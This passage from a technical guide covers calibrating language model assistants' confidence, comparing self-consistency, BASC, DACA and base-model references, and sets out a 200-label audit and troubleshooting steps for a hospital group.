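Two studies found this problem with models' own probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had planned to compute ECE from token probabilities, but found these were significantly biased once the reasoning had named an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the final-answer probabilities of reasoning models can be heavily saturated, with almost all of them close to 100%. On two of its datasets, it therefore interrupted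 the reasoning 95% of the way through, asked for a one-token answer, and used the probabilities at that point.

How well a model's confidence during reasoning predicts correctness depends on the type of training. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems and measured confidence by how concentrated each model's next-token probabilities were. After reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve worse than chance, but confidence over the finished reasoning helped identify correct answers. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of responses raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

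Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's token probabilities on the smaller model's attempts, had the opposite effect. The model's confidence was informative before it began reasoning, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. The same filter reduced accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5%. Li and colleagues tested only one starting model, only on mathematics, and they measured the trained models' confidence, not a base model's. Still, their results are a reason not to average token probabilities over a whole response.

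### Self-consistency and the two-sample method

A team can avoid using token probabilities by asking the assistant the same question many times. The self-consistency of an answer is the probability that another, independent response gives an equivalent answer. For example, if the assistant answers 408 and 80 of 100 further responses also give 408, the self-consistency of that answer is about 80%. This method counts different wordings of an answer as the same answer, but it requires a lot of computation.

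*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reduces the computation needed with a method called BASC. It generates two responses to each unlabelled question and records whether their answers match. A single match is weak evidence, but the average over many similar questions is informative. Suppose 50 responses have an average token probability near 0.9, and the second response matches on 31 of those questions. New responses with an average token probability near 0.9 then get a confidence of 62%. BASC does this for all probability levels at once with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function. In deployment, the assistant answers each question only once.

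This method reduced average ECE from 19.7% to 6.9% across 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five datasets, compared with 5.1% for a similar method that used correct answers. It didn't make the token probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A second version, which learns a new score from the model's hidden states, separated them somewhat better but had a slightly higher ECE of 8.3%.

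BASC works poorly when a model consistently makes the same error. If an assistant repeats the same medical myth in every response, its self-consistency is 100% even though its answer is wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) states that agreement is informative when correct answers cluster and incorrect ones scatter. Incorrect answers probably scatter more often when they come from arithmetic slips than when they come from false beliefs. In Zollo and colleagues' tests, self-consistency from 100 responses had an ECE of 3.7% on maths and 14.4% on factual questions. Their mathematical guarantee covers only how well BASC predicts agreement, not correctness.

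### The base model against self-consistency

Zollo and colleagues also tested the base model as a source of confidence, using five Qwen3 reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each reasoning model answered the questions, and its base model then assigned probabilities to the output, once without the reasoning and once with it. The table gives averages over the five models. The error is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

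| Dataset | Accuracy | Base model, answer only (error / AUROC) | Base model, whole response (error / AUROC) | Self-consistency, 100 responses (error / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91% | 80.7% / 0.49 | 40.1% / 0.39 | 3.7% / 0.80 |
| PolyMath (maths in eight languages) | 85% | 67.5% / 0.54 | 36.2% / 0.35 | 6.4% / 0.90 |
| SciQ (science) | 61% | 60.8% / 0.40 | 24.5% / 0.42 | 16.8% / 0.82 |
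| TriviaQA | 49% | 47.9% / 0.50 | 24.5% / 0.36 | 12.3% / 0.89 |
| WebQuestions | 38% | 34.6% / 0.48 | 13.6% / 0.43 | 20.4% / 0.72 |

Only on WebQuestions, with the whole response, does the base model have a lower error than self-consistency, and this seems to be luck. On GSM8K, the error and the Brier score of 0.235 are consistent with an average confidence of about 50%. A similar average confidence on WebQuestions would be only 12 points above the accuracy of 38%, even if confidence were unrelated to which answers were right.

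The AUROC figures are more serious than the calibration errors. With the whole response, the base model was less confident in right answers than in wrong ones on all five datasets. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because dividing the logit of each confidence by a positive number does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

### What could explain the failure

Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning and much greater ability make the assistant's output too unlike anything the base model was trained to predict. They describe the experiment as a check of this hypothesis, but it shows only that these two base-model scores did badly on one model family. Several other causes would have led to the same result.

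When the base models scored only the answer, without the reasoning, the Brier scores on the three factual datasets were 0.595, 0.469 and 0.352. These are almost equal to the assistants' accuracies, which happens when nearly every confidence is close to zero. The prompt may be one reason. Tan and colleagues' base models had five solved examples in the prompt and were well calibrated on TriviaQA. Zollo and colleagues' prompt told the assistants to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. If the base models got that same prompt followed directly by the answer, the answer would be an unlikely continuation, whether or not it was right.

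On maths, the gap in ability probably also contributes. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated on maths when they answer immediately, so a low probability may accurately reflect how rarely the base model can solve such problems without reasoning. This explanation has some experimental support, though not from the Qwen3 test.

Responses to factual questions averaged between about 530 and 1,740 tokens, and the answers took up only a few of them, so wording must affect the whole-response score. But wording can't be the full explanation, because the assistants' own token probabilities, averaged over whole responses in the same way, had an AUROC of 0.655 across all 36 combinations. Something about the base model's probabilities seems to reverse the ranking of right and wrong answers. If the Qwen3 models behave like Li and colleagues' distilled model, their wrong attempts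 may contain more predictable text, but that is conjecture.

Saturation, the best-documented problem with reasoning models, would push confidence towards 100%, so it doesn't explain why both base-model scores were far too low on maths. To see its effect, a researcher would have to keep the reasoning in the base model's prompt and score only the tokens of the final answer. Comparing that version with an answer-only version that includes solved examples would distinguish between most of these explanations, and it would need no models or labels beyond those that Zollo and colleagues already used.

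## Testing a fitted temperature and recognising what went wrong

The same method can work well on one task and badly on another. When Luo, Lin and colleagues applied DACA to Qwen2.5-14B, they got an ECE of 6.4% on medical questions and 21.7% on the sentiment of tweets. A team can't tell from unlabelled data which result it will get, so the hospital group should label a small sample before it relies on the corrected confidence. About 200 questions are enough to find large errors, if the group checks agreement and disagreement questions separately. With that many labels, it may not need a label-free method.

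### An audit with 200 labels

The audit has five steps:

1. Run both models on a few thousand recent questions that played no part in choosing the prompt, the reference or the temperature. This gives the disagreement rate without any labels.
2. Pick 100 agreement questions and 100 disagreement questions at random. Have a doctor answer them without seeing either model's answer.
3. For each kind of question, compare the assistant's accuracy with its average confidence at three temperatures: 1 (no correction), the label-free temperature, and one fitted on the new labels.
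4. Draw a separate reliability diagram for each kind, with four or five bins that hold equal numbers of questions.
5. Combine the two sets of results, weighting each by its share of the unlabelled questions.

The group can test the label-free temperature on all 200 labelled questions, since none of the labels were used to fit it. The labelled temperature would look slightly too good on the questions used to fit it. To avoid this, the group can split the labelled questions into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested on every part. The fit needs the same weights as step 5, because disagreement questions make up half the sample but probably less of the real workload.

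An accuracy of a, measured on n questions, has a standard error of √[a(1 − a)/n]. This is about 3 points for 200 questions at 70% accuracy, and about 6.5 points for 60 questions at 50%. The 95% margin is roughly twice as wide. An audit of either size can therefore detect a 15-point error, but it can't confirm that the model's confidence is within 2 or 3 points of its true accuracy.

If the models disagreed on 30% of questions, a simple random sample of 200 would contain about 60 disagreement questions. Picking 100 disagreement and 100 agreement questions instead reduces the standard error on disagreement questions to 5 percentage points. With the accuracies of the ten-question pool, this choice raises the standard error on agreement questions only from 3.0 to 3.6 points, and the estimate of overall accuracy is about as precise as before.

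The reliability diagrams will be rough, since a bin of 25 questions with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The group should therefore look at whether the whole curve lies above or below the diagonal and ignore single bins. *Calzone* (Fan and colleagues, 2025), a Python package for measuring calibration, can add error bars to the diagram.

ECE is a poor summary of calibration on a test of 200 questions. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 25% and 100% would have an ECE of about 7% by chance alone. The Brier score doesn't have this upward bias.

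### Errors that cancel

Pooling all the questions can hide large errors even when there are plenty of labels. In the ten-question pool, DACA leaves the model 14.5 points underconfident on agreement questions and 20.5 points overconfident on the others, but these errors partly cancel, so the pooled error is only 4 points. With 200 randomly chosen labels, the group couldn't distinguish the pooled error from chance, but each separate error would be more than three standard errors from zero.

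The pooled error also depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagreed on 41% of the pooled questions instead of 30%, overall accuracy would fall to 70.5%, which is the assistant's confidence. The pooled error would then disappear, although the errors on the two kinds of question would be as large as before. At 50% disagreement, the assistant would be 3 points overconfident overall.

On real data the cancellation is probably only partial, because an assistant's lower confidence on disagreement questions would put some of those questions into different bins.

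DiCal, the revised version of Dual-Align, responds to this problem with an agreement-informed ECE. The simplest measure of this type, which isn't necessarily DiCal's own formula, computes ECE separately for the two kinds of question and then takes a weighted average:

split ECE = (1 − π) × ECE on agreement questions + π × ECE on disagreement questions

where π is the disagreement rate. In the ten-question pool it gives a different picture from ordinary ECE:

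| Correction | Pooled ECE | Split ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.8% | 0.242 |
| Naive alignment | 17.3% | 21.6% | 0.220 |
| Agreement questions only (DACA) | 4.0% | 16.3% | 0.192 |
| Best single temperature with labels | 0% | 14.7% | 0.190 |
| DACA's temperature on agreement questions, 4.3 on disagreement questions | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.179 |

The last row is the two-temperature correction from the discussion of SupportCal. That correction seemed to make calibration worse, although it improved the Brier score. Split ECE, which ranks all five corrections in the same order as the Brier score, shows that it was an improvement. If the group had relied on pooled ECE, it would have chosen the labelled temperature, which leaves the assistant 24.5 points overconfident on the disagreement questions.

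Splitting the questions halves the number in a typical bin, so split ECE has a larger upward bias in small samples. It also can't detect errors that cancel within one kind of question, for example between cardiology and dermatology.

### Does calibration improve selective answering?

In selective answering, the assistant answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other questions to a person. Luo and colleagues report that on MedMCQA, accuracy on the questions the assistant answered was higher after DACA at every threshold from 0.55 to 0.95, and the gain grew with the threshold. Tan and colleagues report the same pattern for BaseCal-Proj on TriviaQA.

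These comparisons keep the threshold fixed, but a higher temperature lowers every confidence, so fewer answers pass. The remaining answers are the ones with the highest confidence, which are usually the most accurate. Here is an invented example with 400 yes-or-no questions:

| Questions | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 95% | 81% | 81% |
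| 100 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 82% | 68% | 68% |

With a threshold of 80%, the uncorrected assistant answers all 400 questions and gets 79% of them right. At T = 2 it answers only the first 200 and gets 86% right. But the group could have got the same 200 answers from the uncorrected assistant by setting the threshold at 95%. The correction made the assistant answer fewer questions without making it better at identifying its errors.

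Calibration is still useful here because it lets the threshold be read as a probability of being right. A group that wants every accepted answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right can set the calibrated threshold at 80%. On the uncorrected scale, the right threshold is between 90% and 95%, and the group would need labels to find it.

To test whether a method improves the ranking itself, the group should compare accuracy at equal coverage (the same share of questions answered). It can sort the answers by confidence under each method, accept the top 70% of each, and compare the accuracy of the two sets.

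Temperature scaling can't change accuracy at equal coverage for questions with two options, and with more options it can change it only a little. The confidence in an answer is

confidence = 1 / [1 + sum over other options of exp(−gap/T)]

where the gap is the chosen option's logit minus the other option's logit. At a low temperature the smallest gap matters most, and at a high temperature the average gap does. Suppose one answer has gaps of 3, 6 and 7, and another has gaps of 2, 5 and 6. The first answer has the higher confidence at every temperature, because each of its gaps is larger. Two answers can swap places only if one has a clearer lead over its runner-up and the other has a clearer lead over the remaining options.

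Methods that use a different score for each answer can change the ranking much more. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, Tan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.147 for BaseCal-ReEval and 0.180 for DACA. Their ECEs differ by only one point, so most of the difference in Brier score probably arises because BaseCal-ReEval separates right answers from wrong ones better.

### Why published results aren't comparable

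The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU after DACA is 8.0% in one paper, 10.3% in another and 7.0% in a third. All three use the same post-trained model and the same benchmark:

| | Luo and colleagues (DACA) | Luo, Wang and colleagues (Dual-Align) | Tan and colleagues (BaseCal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before correction | 21.0% | 20.7% | 25.7% |
| ECE after DACA | 8.0% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Questions used for fitting | Each subject's small validation set | 30% of the pooled test questions | 10,000 training questions |
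| Temperatures | One per subject | One | One |
| Averaging | Over 57 subjects and five prompts | Over three random splits of the pooled questions | All test questions together |
| Solved examples in the prompt | None | None | Five |

The averaging alone could explain much of the difference. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, or about 246 per subject. If confidences are spread evenly, as in the audit example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 6% on a subject of that size, and about 1% on the 9,800 pooled questions Luo, Wang and colleagues used for testing. Much of the 8.0% could therefore be noise, but most of the 10.3% must be real miscalibration. However, pooling also lets errors in different subjects cancel, which lowers the pooled figure.

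The prompt also affects the results. Before correction, the assistant was about five points worse calibrated in Tan and colleagues' setup, which had solved examples in the prompt. In Luo, Wang and colleagues' test, rewording the instruction alone changed DACA's ECE for Llama-3.1-8B by up to 2.7 points, almost as much as the results for Qwen2.5-7B vary between the three papers.

Even labelled temperature scaling is an inconsistent baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 8.7% with it, while Tan and colleagues measured 22.6%, hardly better than no correction. Tan and colleagues fitted the temperature on training questions, which may differ from the test questions, and their implementation may also treat the model's confidence differently. Whatever the reason for the gap, BaseCal's advantage over this baseline on MMLU is little evidence of how it would compare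 with a temperature fitted on well-matched labels.

Brier scores can be hard to compare between papers because there is more than one way to compute them. Luo and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.211 for Llama-3-8B on MMLU before correction, with an ECE of 17.8%. Luo, Wang and colleagues report a higher score of 0.461 for Llama-3.1-8B, although its ECE is only 10.8%. Luo, Wang and colleagues probably added the squared errors for all four options, while Luo and colleagues used only the confidence in the chosen answer.

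A team that wants to choose between methods should therefore compare results within one paper, or run both methods on its own questions.

### Symptoms and likely causes

The table lists the most likely problems and how to check for each:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature is very high, or still rising when the optimiser stops | Disagreement questions dominate the fit, or no finite temperature is best | Compare the mean logit under the reference with the plain mean, both averaged over the fitting questions. If it isn't higher, the best temperature is infinite | Remove disagreement questions or give them less weight. If that fails, change the prompt or the reference |
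| The assistant is underconfident on most answers | The fit overshot, or the reference is underconfident | Compare the two models' average confidence on agreement questions | After an overshoot, refit on agreement questions. Otherwise fit with labels |
| It is overconfident only on disagreement questions | One temperature doesn't suit both kinds of question | Draw separate reliability diagrams | Send disagreements to a doctor, or fit a second temperature with labels |
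| It is overconfident on both kinds | The reference is overconfident or has a bad prompt | Compare the base model's confidence with its own accuracy on the labelled questions, and add up the probabilities of the option letters | Fix the prompt, try another base model or fit with labels |
| The error grows after deployment | The mix of questions has changed | Track the disagreement rate and average confidence on new questions | Refit on recent questions and repeat the audit |
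| Confidence is near 100% after long reasoning, even in wrong answers | The reasoning has already stated the answer | Compare average confidence in right and wrong answers | Use self-consistency instead of the base model |

The ten-question pool shows how to separate the two causes of underconfidence. After naive alignment, the assistant's confidence on agreement questions is 57% and the base model's is 70%, so the group can see without labels that the fit has overshot. After DACA, both models have a confidence of about 70%, so the fit has worked as intended. The group needs labels to find out that 85% of the answers are right and that the base model is itself underconfident on these questions.

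A change in the mix of questions can make a fitted temperature much less accurate. When Tan and colleagues applied temperatures fitted with labels on one free-form dataset to another, ECE rose by as much as 21.6 points. Label-free fitting allows the temperature to be refitted without new labels when the questions change, but tracking the disagreement rate won't catch every change. If the hospital began to receive questions about a disease on which both models give the same wrong answers, accuracy would fall while the disagreement rate stayed the same.

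### When labels make the label-free method unnecessary

Fitting the temperature with labels is the better choice if its sampling error is smaller than the systematic error of the label-free fit. For an assistant that is right about 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels, 3.2 with 200 and 1.4 with 1,000. A temperature fitted to those labels will leave the average confidence off by a similar amount.

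DACA's systematic error is harder to estimate. In the six comparisons by Luo, Wang and colleagues where labelled scaling had thousands of labels, DACA's ECE was 1.3 to 20 points higher, with a median difference of about 5. With 84 labels, a labelled fit has a standard error of 5 points, so about 100 labels should typically do as well as DACA, and 200 to 300 should usually do better.

This estimate is rough because it is based on sampling error, not on an experiment that varied the number of labels, and because a difference in ECE isn't quite the same as an error in average confidence. The original MMLU results suggest an even lower break-even point, since labelled scaling with about 27 labels per subject roughly tied with DACA. However, ECE is so noisy on individual subjects that the noise could hide a real difference between the two methods.

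In four of the same six comparisons, Dual-Align's ECE was within 1.4 points of labelled scaling's. Reducing the sampling error to that level would take about 1,000 labels, so where Dual-Align works this well, a few hundred labels may not improve on it. In the other two comparisons, its ECE was 3 and 6 points higher than labelled scaling's. The group can't know how well Dual-Align has worked without labelling some questions.

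With fewer than about 50 labels, the group should probably fit the temperature without them and use them to look for large errors. With 200 or more from the right mix of questions, it should normally fit on the labels and keep the label-free temperature as a check. With a number in between, it can fit both ways and compare the average confidences. If the averages are similar, the choice of temperature matters little. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, the reference is probably wrong.

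When labels are scarce, the group can also use a simpler rule and set the temperature so that average confidence matches accuracy on the labelled answers. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks (code)* reports that this works about as well as temperature scaling. The rule is easy to explain to a doctor, but like the standard fit, it fails if every labelled answer is correct.

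Label-free fitting remains attractive for a team with many different kinds of question. A hospital group that wants a separate temperature for each of twenty specialties, with 200 labels per specialty, would need 4,000 labels. Frequent updates to the assistant are a weaker reason to avoid labelling, because the group can reuse the doctor's answers to the same questions for every new version.

If the group is willing to run the base model in deployment, it can make better use of its labels by fitting a separate temperature to each kind of question. The labels show how often the assistant is right when the two models disagree, which the base model couldn't show. In the ten-question pool, this gives temperatures of about 1.7 and 4.5 and removes the calibration error on both kinds. The Brier score falls to 0.164, compared with 0.190 for the best single temperature and 0.192 for DACA.
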